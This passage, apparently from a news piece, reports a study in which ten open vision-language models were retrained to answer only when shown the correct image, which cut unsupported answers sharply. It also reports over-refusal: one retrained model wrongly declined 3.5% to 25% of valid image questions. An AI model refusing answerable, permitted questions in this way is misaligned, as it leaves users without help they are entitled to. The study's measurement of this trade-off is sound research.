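Ahmed and colleagues instead retrained ten open models to answer a question only when given the correct image, and to decline otherwise. They paired each training question with its correct image, a blank image, another image of the same type and an unrelated image. Before this training, the models gave unsupported answers to between 45% and 88% of questions with a blank or wrong image. Afterwards, they did so for between 3% and 18%.

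The retrained models no longer invented findings on blank images. Most of their remaining errors were on wrong images of the right type, such as another patient's MRI. The retraining also made models refuse some questions they could have answered. Across four training runs, one model wrongly declined to answer for 3.5% to 25% of valid images.
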